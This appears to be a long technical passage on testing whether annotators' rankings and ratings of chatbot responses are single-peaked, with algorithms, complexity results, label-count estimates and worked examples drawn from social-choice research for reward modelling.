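| Annotator | R | C | P | W | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 40 | 90 | 75 | 10 | C ≻ P ≻ R ≻ W |
| Fay | 15 | 60 | 85 | 60 | P ≻ C ∼ W ≻ R |
| Gita | 95 | 55 | 20 | 20 | R ≻ C ≻ P ∼ W |

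A profile of ratings is possibly single-peaked if there is an axis on which, for every annotator and every cut-off, the responses rated at or above the cut-off are consecutive. The developer can write each of these sets as a row of a table with a column for each response, putting a 1 for responses in the set and a 0 for the rest. She then looks for an order of the columns that makes the 1s consecutive in every row.

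The next table shows the rows with the columns in alphabetical order and then rearranged. It leaves out rows with a single 1 and rows with no 0, because their ones are consecutive in any column order.

| Set | Columns C, P, R, W | Columns R, C, P, W |
|---|---|---|
| Emil's best two | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Emil's best three | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Fay's best three | 1 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 1 |
| Gita's best two | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |

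With the columns in alphabetical order, the last two rows have a 0 between ones. Such a gap is a V-valley, the only kind of valley that matters for ratings. Gita's row, for example, has P between C and R, both of which she prefers to P. With the columns in the order R, C, P, W, no row has a gap, so this axis fits all three annotators.

A fourth annotator, Hugo, dislikes compromises and rates R and W equally high and C and P equally low. His row has ones for R and W only, so R must be next to W. Gita's row requires R to be next to C, and Emil's requires C to be next to P, so the axis must be W, R, C, P. But Fay's best three are C, P and W, and R separates W from the other two on this axis, so the four annotators have no common axis.

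With four responses, a person can find the right order by eye. For larger tables, Kellogg Booth and George Lueker published a method in 1976 that takes time proportional to the size of the table. It uses a structure called a PQ-tree to store all the orders that are still possible. At some branching points, the branches can be rearranged freely, while at others their order can only be reversed. Each new row rules out the orders that would separate its ones.

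In the example, the four columns can be ordered in 24 ways. Emil's two rows reduce these to 12 and then 8, Fay's row leaves 4, and Gita's leaves 2, which are R, C, P, W and its mirror image. Without Gita's row, C and P could swap places. The developer can therefore also see from the tree whether the data determine the axis or leave several candidates.

Complete rankings can also fit several axes. *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity* (Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, 2008) gives two rankings of seven candidates that fit four of the 2,520 possible axes. A developer who used only the first axis a program returned might read too much into the positions of responses that could have gone elsewhere.

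Each annotator contributes at most m rows of m entries, so the method takes O(m²·n) time. John Bartholdi and Michael Trick introduced it for complete rankings in 1986. Lackner's 2014 paper on incomplete preferences left open whether a fast method existed for all rankings with ties. Fitzsimmons (2016) showed in *Single-Peaked Consistency for Weak Orders Is Easy* that the table of zeros and ones also works for these rankings.

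The method fails if annotators haven't seen all the responses. Each row needs a 0 or a 1 in every column, but if an annotator has judged only three of a hundred responses, there is no basis for choosing the other 97 values. Filling them in consistently is the hard problem again.

### Using one ranking as a guide

Complete rankings allow a faster method. Escoffier and colleagues build the axis from the outside in, starting with the responses that annotators rank last. If three different responses each come last in at least one ranking, no axis exists. Otherwise, the method puts the last-ranked responses at the ends of the axis, removes them from every ranking and repeats the process with the remaining responses. This takes O(m·n) time, proportional to the amount of data.

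Fitzsimmons and Lackner adapt this idea to ratings with ties. Their method needs one complete ranking as a guide, and Emil's will do. The developer takes the responses from Emil's worst to his best and puts each in the leftmost or rightmost free place:

1. W goes at the right-hand end, though either end would do.
2. R could go beside W or at the left-hand end. Beside W, it would lie between P and W, and Fay ranks it below both. R therefore goes on the left.
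3. P could go beside R or beside W. Beside R, it would lie between R and C, and Gita ranks it below both. P therefore goes beside W.
4. C takes the last place, which gives the axis R, C, P, W.

At each step, the developer also has to check the responses that don't yet have a place. If Hugo takes part, putting R on the left would put C and P between R and W, but Hugo prefers both R and W to C and P. Fay's ranking rules out the right-hand place, so the method stops at the second step and reports that no axis exists. If both places had been allowed, the developer could have chosen either. Fitzsimmons and Lackner prove that she never has to change an earlier choice.

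For each annotator, these checks require only her favourite among the responses already placed on each side and her most and least preferred among the unplaced ones. The method can keep track of these as it places responses, so it takes O(m·n) time.

The guide can combine several annotators' rankings. Suppose Emil had given C and P the same rating, so that nobody's ranking was complete. W would still be his only last-placed response, so it would go last in the guide. With W removed, R would be his only last-placed response, so it would go just above W. Gita ranks P below C, so the guide would again be C ≻ P ≻ R ≻ W. Using this guide adds no new assumption, because on any axis that fits the annotators, each response must be at one end of those that remain when it is removed.

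This search for a guide can fail. In an example from Fitzsimmons, two annotators rank the same candidate last of six and tie the same two just above it. Once the last candidate is removed, neither annotator has a single last choice. The table of zeros and ones still yields an axis.

The table also works for top orders, such as rankings of the best three of nine. Fitzsimmons and Lackner give a more direct method that tries each response at the left-hand end and extends the axis to the right. Suppose the axis so far is R, C, P and an annotator ranks P first, C second and W third, with the rest tied last. W must come next because the annotator's top three must be next to each other on the axis. This method also takes O(m²·n) time, but it is easier to program than a PQ-tree.

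### When some responses are unseen

Often each annotator rates or ranks only the responses she has seen. Fitzsimmons and Lackner call this a local weak order, meaning a ranking with ties over some responses and no information about the others. The annotators in the Betweenness proof have this kind of order, so deciding whether a common axis exists is NP-complete. For local weak orders, however, the problem becomes easy if one annotator gives a complete ranking.

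The method turns the search for an axis into a 2-SAT problem, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of two statements to be true. Computers can solve 2-SAT in time proportional to the length of the list.

Here, the statements have the form "R is left of C". For every pair of responses, exactly one must be left of the other. Suppose an annotator has seen R, C and P, and ranks P below both of the others. P must then not lie between them, which takes two conditions:

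- P is left of R, or C is left of P. This rules out the order R, P, C.
- R is left of P, or P is left of C. This rules out the order C, P, R.

These conditions could have a solution that doesn't describe a line, such as one that puts R left of C, C left of P, and P left of R. In such a circle, each of the three responses is to the right of one and to the left of another, so each counts as lying between the other two. A complete ranking prevents this because the annotator who gave it puts one of the three last, and her conditions forbid that response from lying between the others.

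Without her ranking, the developer would have to rule out circles directly, with conditions such as "if R is left of C and C is left of P, then R is left of P". Each of these conditions links three statements, and 2-SAT allows only two, so the fast method would no longer apply. When her ranking is available, the method needs at most a few conditions for each annotator and each set of three responses, so it takes O(m³·n) time for m responses and n annotators.

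A complete ranking helps here but not in the Set Splitting proof because the two kinds of valley restrict the axis differently. Once the guide is known, each response can only go on the left or the right. Avoiding a V-valley then means putting two particular responses on the same side or, in other cases, on opposite sides. Avoiding a U-valley can involve three responses, which can't all go on one side. If annotators rank everything they have seen, only V-valleys need to be checked, but separate comparisons can also form U-valleys.

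### Easy and hard formats

The table shows what these results mean for common forms of feedback when all the annotators judge responses from one shared set. It leaves out feedback in which each annotator gives only one comparison or one best-of-N choice, because such feedback fits every axis.

| Feedback from each annotator | Kind of order | Without a complete ranking | With a complete ranking in the profile |
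|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Total order | Does not arise | O(m·n) |
| Rating of every response | Weak order | O(m²·n) | O(m·n) |
| Ranking of the best few | Top order | O(m²·n) | O(m·n) |
| Rating or ranking of the responses she has seen | Local weak order | NP-complete | O(m³·n) |
| Scattered pairwise comparisons | Partial order | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The hard formats are the ones that suit large sets, because nobody has to judge everything.

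A developer who has yet to collect such data can choose the easier of the two hard formats, which asks each annotator for the worst of three responses. If just one person also ranks the whole set, the 2-SAT method will find an axis or show that none exists. A complete ranking gives no such guarantee when each annotator instead compares two separate pairs.

The complete ranking has to come from a real annotator. If the developer invents one, the test becomes whether a single axis fits both the annotators' rankings and the invented one, so it may fail even when the annotators share an axis. The real annotator's ranking is also part of the profile being tested, so one odd preference in it could make the whole profile fail.

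### Trying every axis

Nine responses have only 181,440 possible axes, so a computer can test them all. If ten annotators each pick the worst of three responses drawn from the nine, testing every axis takes at most 1.8 million simple checks, which take about a second or less. A developer analysing the responses to one prompt can therefore ignore the hardness results.

Trying every axis becomes impractical at around 15 responses. When annotators rank the responses they have seen, a faster method is to build the axis from left to right, storing only which responses have been placed, not their order. A response can be added next if no annotator ranks it below both a response already placed and one still to be placed. For m responses, this takes at most m·2^(m−1) steps, the same bound as for finding a Kemeny ranking from smaller sets.

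| Responses | Axes, up to reversal | Steps when building from left to right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 181,440 | 2,304 |
| 15 | 654 billion | 245,760 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 10 million |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10^32 | 16 billion |

This shortcut doesn't work for scattered comparisons, because detecting a U-valley requires a record of which of four responses came first, and the shortcut doesn't keep one. *On Exact Algorithms for Permutation CSP* (Kim and Gonçalves, 2012) finds the same divide among ordering problems in general. If each condition involves at most three items, the time grows roughly as 2^m. If conditions may involve four, the paper proves that no algorithm can do much better than trying every order, assuming that a standard problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The proof allows any condition on four items, and U-valleys are only one kind, so a faster method for scattered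 comparisons may still exist.

For larger sets, a developer can use a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy conditions of any length. An axis on a hundred responses needs 4,950 true-or-false statements, one for each pair, about which response is further left, and 323,400 conditions to rule out circles of three. Annotators' valleys add further conditions. Solvers often handle problems of this size, but they aren't guaranteed to finish on a particular dataset. The developer can quickly check any axis the solver finds, but if it runs out of time, she won't know whether one exists.

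Fitzsimmons and Lackner used a SAT solver in their program for rankings with ties because it was simpler and more reliable than programming a PQ-tree. They ran the program on all 379 profiles of rankings with ties then available in PrefLib, an online library of preference data, and none was possibly single-peaked. The median running time was 0.02 seconds, the average 0.8 seconds and the longest 20.2 seconds on a desktop processor. Some profiles had more than 1,000 candidates, and some had more than 25,000 distinct votes. Because none of the profiles had a common axis, these times show how quickly the program can rule out every axis, but not how long it takes to find an axis in a large profile when one exists. The tests also didn't cover scattered comparisons, for which the program was not designed.

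## Is the majority consistent when pairs are missing?

Partial rankings can all fit one axis and still produce a majority cycle, because only the annotators who compared a pair vote on it. Sometimes the axis shows how the missing votes would have gone, and counting them removes the cycle. Otherwise, a developer can trust the recorded majorities if she assigned pairs to annotators at random and collected enough labels on each pair, but not if annotators' opinions affect which pairs they judge.

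### Fishburn's five annotators

Fitzsimmons and Lackner reproduce a small profile from a 1973 book by Peter Fishburn. If we apply it to the ibuprofen question, one annotator ranks C ≻ R ≻ P and two rank P ≻ C ≻ R. The other two rank R first and don't compare C with P.

| Pair | Votes | No answer | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| R against P | 3–2 | 0 | R |
| P against C | 2–1 | 2 | P |
| C against R | 3–2 | 0 | C |

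R beats P, P beats C and C beats R, so there is no Condorcet winner. Yet all five annotators' rankings fit the axis R, C, P. The three complete rankings are single-peaked on it, and so are the other two if completed as R ≻ C ≻ P. Black's theorem doesn't rule out the cycle, because two of the five votes on C and P are missing.

In this case, the axis determines the missing votes. The first annotator ranks P last and the next two rank R last, so P and R must be at the ends and C in the middle. On that axis, anyone who prefers R to C also prefers C to P. Both missing votes therefore go to C, which now beats P by 3–2 instead of losing 1–2. The majority ranking becomes C ≻ R ≻ P. The median of the five peaks (R, R, C, P, P) is also C.

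The repair depends heavily on the axis. Of the four ways to fill in the two missing votes, only the one where both annotators choose C over P removes the cycle. If either would really have chosen P, P wins by at least 3–2 and the cycle is genuine. The cycle is also genuine if both annotators find C and P equally good, because then no votes are missing.

A consistent majority can be misleading too. Suppose the developer had asked all five annotators to pick only the best of the three responses. R and P would get two votes each and C one. Such votes can't produce a cycle, because one response beats another exactly when more annotators pick it. But C would come last, although it beats both R and P by majority vote when the annotators' rankings are complete.

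Some voting rules can still be computed quickly without a consistent majority. Fitzsimmons and Lackner list several that are NP-hard in general but take polynomial time on possibly single-peaked rankings with ties. These include Young's rule and the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which picks a fixed number of responses so that annotators find at least one they rank highly. For reward modelling, this speed doesn't make up for losing a consistent majority, since computing time is rarely a problem with a handful of responses.

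### What one answer settles

If a developer knows the axis, she can infer an annotator's preferences on many other pairs from a single comparison. Suppose eight responses are numbered from 1, the most cautious, to 8, the most frank. An annotator who prefers 4 to 5 has her peak at 4 or further left, so she must rank 4 ≻ 5 ≻ 6 ≻ 7 ≻ 8. That answer determines 10 of the 28 pairs. The opposite answer also determines 10, because it implies 5 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1.

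The developer shouldn't simply add these inferred comparisons to the vote counts. Suppose everyone compares 4 with 5, and 38 per cent prefer 4. Another 7 per cent have 5 as their favourite. Both groups prefer 5 to 6 and everyone else prefers 6, so 6 wins that pair by 55 to 45. But from the answers about 4 and 5, the developer can infer a preference between 5 and 6 only for the first 38 per cent, all of whom prefer 5. Counting the inferred comparisons would therefore make 5 the unanimous choice, when the developer can conclude only that at least 38 per cent prefer 5 to 6.

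### Possible and necessary winners

When the axis leaves some votes undetermined, the developer can still check which responses might win. *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) defines a possible winner as a candidate that wins in at least one completion of the profile, and a necessary winner as one that wins in every completion. It also gives a test for Condorcet winners that needs only vote counts. A response is a necessary winner if it beats every other response even when all missing votes count against it, and a possible winner if it does so when all missing votes count for it.

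In Fishburn's profile, C is the only possible Condorcet winner by this test, since R and P each lose a pair on which everyone voted. But C isn't a necessary winner unless the completions must fit the axis.

*Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation* (Walsh, 2007) considers only completions that are single-peaked on a known axis. For each annotator, the developer finds the leftmost and rightmost responses that could still be her favourite. The possible winners range from the median of the leftmost favourites to the median of the rightmost ones. If the two medians are the same response, that response is the necessary winner.

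It is easy to work out an annotator's possible favourites. If a response loses to one on its right, her peak must be to the right of the loser, and vice versa. Here are five annotators on the axis R, C, P, W, where W is the one-word answer:

| Annotator's answers | Leftmost possible favourite | Rightmost possible favourite |
|---|---|---|
| R ≻ C | R | R |
| C ≻ P | R | C |
| C ≻ R and P ≻ W | C | P |
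| P ≻ C | P | W |
| W ≻ P | W | W |

The medians are C and P, so either could win, but R and W can't. The result depends on the third annotator's preference between C and P, which is still unknown, because both medians will become whichever one she prefers. The developer therefore needs seven answers in total, out of the 30 in five complete rankings. Without the axis, all four responses would still be possible winners after the first six answers.

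The axis also helps when the developer adds a response after the vote. Suppose five annotators' favourites are R, C, C, P and P, so C wins, and the developer then generates a new response that belongs between C and P on the axis. C still beats all the old responses, so only C or the new response can win. The annotator who favours R prefers C to the new response, and the two who favour P prefer the new response to C. The developer therefore only needs to ask the two who favour C whether they prefer the new response.

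Single-peakedness doesn't make every voting rule this easy to handle. Single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. Walsh proves that finding the possible winners under this rule stays NP-complete for single-peaked votes, even with only three candidates, if some votes carry more weight than others.

The bigger difficulty with reward-model data is that it is sparse. In the 2020 survey *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*, Lang observes that almost every candidate is typically a possible winner when people rank only the few candidates they know. Suppose 280 annotators each judge one of the 28 pairs of eight responses, with ten annotators per pair. At most ten of the 280 annotators have voted against a response on any pair, so without an axis all eight could still win.

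Lang describes the alternative of counting the share of completions in which a response wins. Using that share means treating all completions as equally likely. C wins in only one of the four completions of Fishburn's profile, but no other completion fits the axis.

### Counting silence against a majority

A stricter voting rule avoids Fishburn's cycle without filling in missing votes. In *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues place x above y only if the annotators who prefer x to y outnumber all the others, including those who haven't compared the two. C still beats R and R still beats P, each with three votes out of five. P no longer beats C, because it has only two votes.

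Pini and colleagues would not count this result as consistent, because the majority ranks C above R and R above P, but not C above P. A reward model can still use this result, since scores in the order C, R, P agree with both remaining majorities.

Suppose x beats y only when more than half of all annotators say they prefer x to y. This rule never produces a cycle if the profile is possibly single-peaked. Any such majority also holds in every completion of the partial rankings. At least one completion is single-peaked and so has no majority cycle, which means the stated majorities can't form one either. The developer only needs to know that a suitable axis exists, not which one it is.

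Pini and colleagues need stronger conditions to guarantee a fully transitive result. Their first extends a condition by the economist Amartya Sen. Every set of three responses must include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked rankings satisfy this because nobody ranks the middle response last. For partial rankings, Pini and colleagues require it in every completion, whether or not that completion is single-peaked. Fishburn's profile fails because the two annotators who favour R could both have the ranking R ≻ P ≻ C, and then each response would come first, second and last in someone's ranking. Pini and colleagues recommend the condition for profiles with few gaps and similar rankings.

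Their second condition suits sparse data. Best-of-N choices always meet it, and so do profiles with one comparison per annotator. The majority is then transitive because it never prefers both x to y and y to z for any three responses x, y and z. If more than half of all annotators preferred x to y and more than half preferred y to z, at least one annotator would have ranked x ≻ y ≻ z, which is impossible with only one comparison or best-of-N choice each.

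The result is consistent, but the rule orders few pairs of responses, if any. With best-of-four choices, it puts a response above the other three if more than half of the annotators pick it, and it never orders those three. If each annotator judges one pair and the developer spreads annotators evenly over six pairs, the rule orders nothing, because only a sixth of the annotators judge any given pair.

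### Pairs assigned at random

If votes are missing by chance, treating every missing vote as a possible vote against the majority is too cautious. Suppose every annotator has a complete single-peaked ranking, and the developer draws annotators at random and assigns their pairs without regard to their opinions. The people who judge C against P are then a random sample of the population, and with enough labels their majority will match the population's. By Black's theorem, the population's strict majorities contain no cycle. If no pair is tied, the recorded majorities therefore converge on a consistent ranking, even if each annotator judges only one pair.

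We can work out how many labels this takes. Let γ be the smallest distance of any true win rate from one half, so that γ = 0.1 when the closest majority is 60–40. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that k independent labels fail to show the right majority on a given pair with probability at most

e^(−2kγ²).

With M pairs, the chance of at least one failure is at most M times this. To keep it below δ, the developer needs

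k ≥ ln(M/δ) / (2γ²)

labels on each pair. Six responses have 15 pairs. For δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives 286 labels per pair, or 4,290 in all. The next table shows how the number per pair changes with the size of the set and the closeness of the vote, keeping δ at 0.05.

| Closest majority | 4 responses | 6 responses | 9 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 60 | 72 | 83 |
| 60–40 | 240 | 286 | 329 |
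| 55–45 | 958 | 1,141 | 1,316 |
| 51–49 | 23,938 | 28,519 | 32,897 |

Adding responses has little effect on the number of labels needed per pair, but halving the majority's margin quadruples it. A developer should probably stop collecting labels for pairs near 50–50 and treat them as ties, because these pairs need the most labels and mistakes about them do the least harm.

The formula somewhat overestimates the number of labels needed. If every pair among six responses were split exactly 60–40, a normal approximation suggests that about 180 labels per pair would be enough, compared with the formula's 286. Labelling errors increase the number needed. If annotators flip 10 per cent of all labels at random, a true 60–40 majority looks like 58–42, and the formula's requirement rises to 446.

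The labels on any one pair must come from different annotators, but the same annotator can judge several pairs. The calculation adds the chances of failure on each pair, which is valid even if failures on different pairs tend to occur together. The requirement can therefore be met by either 286 annotators who each judge all 15 pairs or 4,290 annotators who each judge one pair.

### When opinions decide who answers

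More labels don't help if one side of a disagreement answers less often than the other. In a large population with the same proportions as Fishburn's profile after the repair, 40 per cent rank R ≻ C ≻ P, 20 per cent rank C ≻ R ≻ P and 40 per cent rank P ≻ C ≻ R. Every ranking is single-peaked, and C beats P by 60 to 40.

Now suppose the people who favour refusal skip the question about C and P because they think a chatbot shouldn't give either answer. The remaining 60 per cent of annotators do answer. They consist of 20 per cent who prefer C and 40 per cent who prefer P, so P appears to win by two to one and Fishburn's cycle returns. Collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident of the wrong result.

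Skipping does not bias the recorded majority on a pair if annotators on both sides skip equally often, for instance because the responses are long. Unequal skipping can reverse it. If the true split is 60–40 and the minority always answers, the reversal happens once more than a third of the true majority skip.

A developer who records skips can at least see how wrong the result might be. In the example, 20 per cent of the people shown the pair choose C, 40 per cent choose P and 40 per cent skip, so C's true win rate is between 20 and 60 per cent. If the people who skipped had also said they prefer R to C, their position on the axis would imply that they prefer C to P, and C's win rate would be 60 per cent.

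An interface can create the same problem without anyone skipping. Suppose each annotator first compares R with C, and then compares the response she chose with P. This is a natural way to find her favourite. With 100 annotators in the same proportions, the votes are:

| Question | Who sees it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| R against C | All 100 | C 60, R 40 |
| R against P | The 40 who chose R | R 40, P 0 |
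| C against P | The 60 who chose C | P 40, C 20 |

C beats R, R beats P and P beats C, so the majority preference is cyclic. The annotators who could have changed the result between R and P never saw that pair, and the same is true of P and C.

Comparing the loser with the third response is the better way to test for single-peakedness, but it has a similar flaw. Here it would show P beating R by 40 votes to 20, although annotators prefer R by 60 to 40. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing each annotator's first pair at random and counting majorities from the first answers only. She can still use both answers to test the axis.

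### Three pairs instead of 28

If the developer knows the axis and wants only the winner, she can skip the labels on most pairs. Let F(k) be the share of annotators who prefer response k to its right-hand neighbour. These are exactly the annotators whose peak is at k or further left, so F never decreases from left to right. The median peak is the first response for which F exceeds one half, or the last response if F never does.

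The developer can therefore search for the winner by halving the range. With eight responses, it takes three majority votes:

| Pair | Share who prefer the left response | Winner must be among |
|---|---|---|
| 4 against 5 | 62% | 1 to 4 |
| 2 against 3 | 28% | 3 and 4 |
| 3 against 4 | 40% | 4 |

For γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 205 labels for each of the three pairs, or 615 in total. Without the axis, a developer who knew that a Condorcet winner existed could find it with seven majority votes by comparing the current winner with each new response in turn. Each vote would need a fresh random sample, for a total of 1,736 labels. Labelling all 28 pairs would take 8,876 labels.

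A wrong turn in the search does little harm when the vote is close. Suppose 51 per cent of annotators prefer 4 to 5, but a majority of the sample prefers 5. If the later votes match the true majorities, the search ends at 5. When rankings are single-peaked, anyone who prefers a response to the left of 5 over 5 also prefers 4 to 5, so no response to the left beats 5 by more than 51 to 49.

The search also gives a limited check on the axis, because the three shares must rise from left to right. If 70 per cent had preferred 2 to 3 but only 62 per cent had preferred 4 to 5, at least 8 per cent would have preferred both 2 to 3 and 5 to 4. Those two preferences form a U-valley, so they don't fit the axis.

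A reward model needs scores for all eight responses, not just the best one. If no pair is tied, the population's majority ranking is also single-peaked, so the developer can find it the same way she would find one annotator's ranking. She holds a vote between the two responses at the ends of the axis, removes the loser, and repeats until one response is left. This takes seven votes and, again, 1,736 labels. She should test the axis on other data first, because this method can't reveal that the axis is wrong.

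### Asking one person

*Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2009) uses the same halving search to find one annotator's favourite. The search takes at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ questions for m responses, which is three for eight responses and seven for a hundred. After that, her next choice is always one of the two responses on either side of those she has already ranked, so one question settles each place. The full ranking takes at most m − 2 + ⌈log₂ m⌉ questions.

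Conitzer's method takes nine questions to rank eight responses. Starting from the ends of the axis takes only seven, but reveals the annotator's favourite last. Conitzer's method is better if the annotator might stop early, because her first three answers identify her favourite, which the developer needs for the median. Merge sort, a standard sorting method that needs no axis, can take 17 questions.

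Conitzer also shows how to elicit a ranking when the axis is unknown, using another annotator's complete ranking as a guide. This takes at most 4m − 6 questions for m responses, or 26 for eight responses, which is more than merge sort needs. The limit falls below merge sort's only above about 25 responses, although Conitzer's simulations took closer to 3m questions on average.

The savings are larger for the winner than for the full majority ranking. With 101 annotators and 100 responses on a known axis, the developer can identify every annotator's favourite, and so the winner, with at most 707 questions. Conitzer proves that finding the whole majority ranking of m responses from n annotators can take at least (n + 1)m/4 questions, or 2,550 here, even if the developer can switch back and forth between annotators. The axis doesn't determine how an annotator with a peak in the middle compares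 responses on opposite sides of that peak. In the worst case, the developer has to ask more than half of the annotators about each of 50 such pairs.

If responses have known numerical positions and an annotator ranks them by distance from an ideal point, Conitzer's method needs only 2⌈log₂ m⌉ questions to find the full ranking of m responses. Each question asks the annotator to compare two responses, and the reply shows which side of their midpoint the ideal is on. Fourteen questions would be enough to rank a hundred responses of different lengths. But people may not judge length so symmetrically. Someone who wants as much detail as possible, but won't read more than 300 words, prefers a 100-word response to a 310-word one. Her ranking is single-peaked, but ranking by distance from an ideal length can't produce it.

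## What can be done when annotators are only nearly single-peaked?

One annotator can make a group of any size fail the test for single-peakedness, but can create a majority cycle only where votes are almost tied. So if annotators nearly share an axis, a developer can often still trust the majority, provided she knows roughly how many annotators deviate and how close the votes are. Several other conditions rule out cycles even when no axis comes close to fitting the rankings.

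### One annotator in 201

Suppose 100 annotators rank R ≻ C ≻ P ≻ W and another 100 rank W ≻ P ≻ C ≻ R. These rankings are exact opposites, so they fit only the axis R, C, P, W. One more annotator ranks R ≻ C ≻ W ≻ P. She differs from the first group only in the order of her last two responses, but she ranks P below both its neighbours on the axis, so no axis fits all 201 annotators. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler, 2017) uses the same example, with letters for the candidates, to show how fragile single-peakedness is.

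An annotator could swap two responses by a slip, or because she likes them about equally. If each of 200 annotators had a 1 per cent chance of a slip that breaks the fit, all 200 would fit only 13 per cent of the time. Unlike the test on pooled win rates, the test on individual rankings can fail because of errors that flip every label equally often. With many annotators, a developer therefore learns little from a failed exact test, and should measure how far the rankings are from fitting.

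### Counting the changes

She can measure this distance by counting the fewest changes that would make the rankings fit. Suppose ten annotators, instead of one, rank R ≻ C ≻ W ≻ P. The table shows the fewest changes needed in this example and whether a computer can find the minimum in polynomial time for any profile of complete rankings.

| Change | Fewest needed here | Axis unknown | Axis given |
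|---|---|---|---|
| Delete annotators | 10 | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Delete responses | 1 (P or W) | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Swap neighbours, counted over all rankings | 10 | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Swap neighbours, counted in the worst ranking only | 1 | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Add axes | 1 (R, C, W, P) | Polynomial for one extra axis, NP-complete for two or more | Polynomial |

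Most of these results come from Erdélyi and colleagues. Elkind and colleagues add the later finding that one extra axis is easy.

Measures of how close rankings are to being single-peaked can disagree sharply. Suppose eight responses are numbered along an axis, 100 annotators rank them from 1 to 8, and another 100 rank them from 8 to 1. One more annotator ranks them 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 8 ≻ 7 ≻ 6 ≻ 5. Deleting her makes the remaining rankings single-peaked. If she stays, the developer has to delete three responses, because any two of responses 5 to 8 form a V-valley with any of responses 1 to 4, meaning that she ranks the middle response of the three last.

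The right measure depends on why the rankings aren't quite single-peaked. Swaps suit rankings where annotators made slips or found two responses nearly tied. Deleting a response makes sense if it has no natural place on the axis, for example because it answers a different question. Extra axes help when annotators judge by different criteria, such as caution and length. Deleting annotators is useful for measuring how far the rankings are from single-peaked, but the developer should still count their votes, because someone who ranks the hedged answer last may have good reasons.

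Erdélyi and colleagues prove that counting the swaps needed to make rankings single-peaked is hard by a reduction from Kemeny's rule. They take a set of rankings, add the reverse of each, and attach blocks of extra responses at the top and bottom that are too long to rearrange in a few swaps. Because a ranking and its reverse fit only one axis, the repair with the fewest swaps turns all the original rankings into one shared ranking, which is the Kemeny ranking. Kemeny's rule is NP-hard with four annotators, so counting swaps is NP-hard with eight.

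Deleting responses is easier than deleting annotators because a computer can build the axis from the outside in. At each step, it needs to store only the two responses on each side of the remaining gap and which of them it placed last. Elkind and colleagues report a fast method for deleting annotators that never removes more than twice as many annotators as necessary.

Computational hardness matters little for a single prompt. With nine responses, the developer can try all 181,440 axes and count the annotators who don't fit each one. The smallest count is the fewest annotators she would have to delete to make the rest single-peaked.

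### Testing a sample of annotators

When a population is too large to survey, the developer can estimate its distance from single-peakedness from a sample. *Testing Preferential Domains using Sampling* (Dey, Nath and Shakya, 2019) shows how large the sample must be.

In their simplest test, each sampled annotator ranks the same three responses. If the population's rankings are random, each of the six possible rankings should appear about a sixth of the time. If 90 per cent of annotators share an axis and the rest rank at random, two of the six should each appear less than 2 per cent of the time. Their formula requires 426 annotators to tell these cases apart with at most a 5 per cent risk of error, whether the population is a thousand or a million. In their simulations, about half that number was enough.

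If the 10 per cent can deviate in any way, the formula requires 704 annotators. With three responses, this version of the formula works only if fewer than a third of annotators deviate, because even random rankings of three responses fit an axis once the developer deletes a third of the rankings.

Comparison with random rankings is a weak test, since annotators who merely agree with one another would also pass. A developer is more likely to want to know whether she would have to delete at most 5 per cent of annotators or at least 15 per cent to make the remaining rankings single-peaked. Dey and colleagues show that the sample needed to tell these cases apart doesn't depend on the size of the population either, but their bound more than doubles with each extra response, from about 590,000 annotators for four responses to 65 million for nine.

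A direct calculation shows that far fewer annotators are needed. For each axis, the developer finds the share of sampled annotators who don't fit it, and she accepts the near-fit if the share is at most 10 per cent for some axis. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share for one axis misses the true value by at least 5 percentage points in a given direction with probability at most e^(−2k × 0.05²), where k is the number of annotators. Adding up this risk over all the axes shows that 1,097 annotators for four responses, or 3,021 for nine, keep the risk of error to at most 5 per cent.

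Outlying responses are harder to detect than outlying annotators. A small sample can distinguish a profile with a few misplaced responses from random rankings. But Dey and colleagues prove that the sample must grow in proportion to the number of annotators to distinguish a perfect fit from an arbitrary profile in which many responses must be deleted. The example with eight responses shows why. One annotator in 201 makes it necessary to delete three responses. A random half of the annotators would miss her about half the time, and the developer would then see no sign of a problem because the others fit perfectly.

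All these results assume that annotators have complete rankings and will answer any comparison the developer asks for. The simplest test requires the least from annotators, since each ranks only three responses.

### When a near-fit is enough

Majorities can form a cycle even when the rankings are one swap away from being single-peaked. This happened with Ada, Ben and Dora, where swapping the last two responses in Dora's ranking would have made all three rankings single-peaked. It can also happen in a larger group. Suppose 50 annotators rank R ≻ C ≻ P like Ada, 50 rank C ≻ P ≻ R like Ben, and Dora ranks P ≻ R ≻ C. Then C beats P by 100 to 1, R beats C by 51 to 50, and P beats R by 51 to 50. Erdélyi and colleagues prove that a cycle can occur one swap away from single-peakedness with any odd number of annotators from three upwards.

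Dora could create the cycle only because the other 100 annotators were tied on two pairs. The margin of a majority is the number of votes for it minus the number against. More generally, if d annotators don't fit the axis, removing them changes each margin by at most d, so any majority with a margin above d still holds among the annotators who fit. Strict majorities among those annotators never form a cycle, so every cycle in the full group must include at least one majority with a margin of d or less.

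If 5 per cent of annotators deviate, for instance, a cycle must include a majority of 52.5 per cent or less. The developer can use this rule with any axis, not just the best one, by taking d to be the number of annotators who don't fit it.

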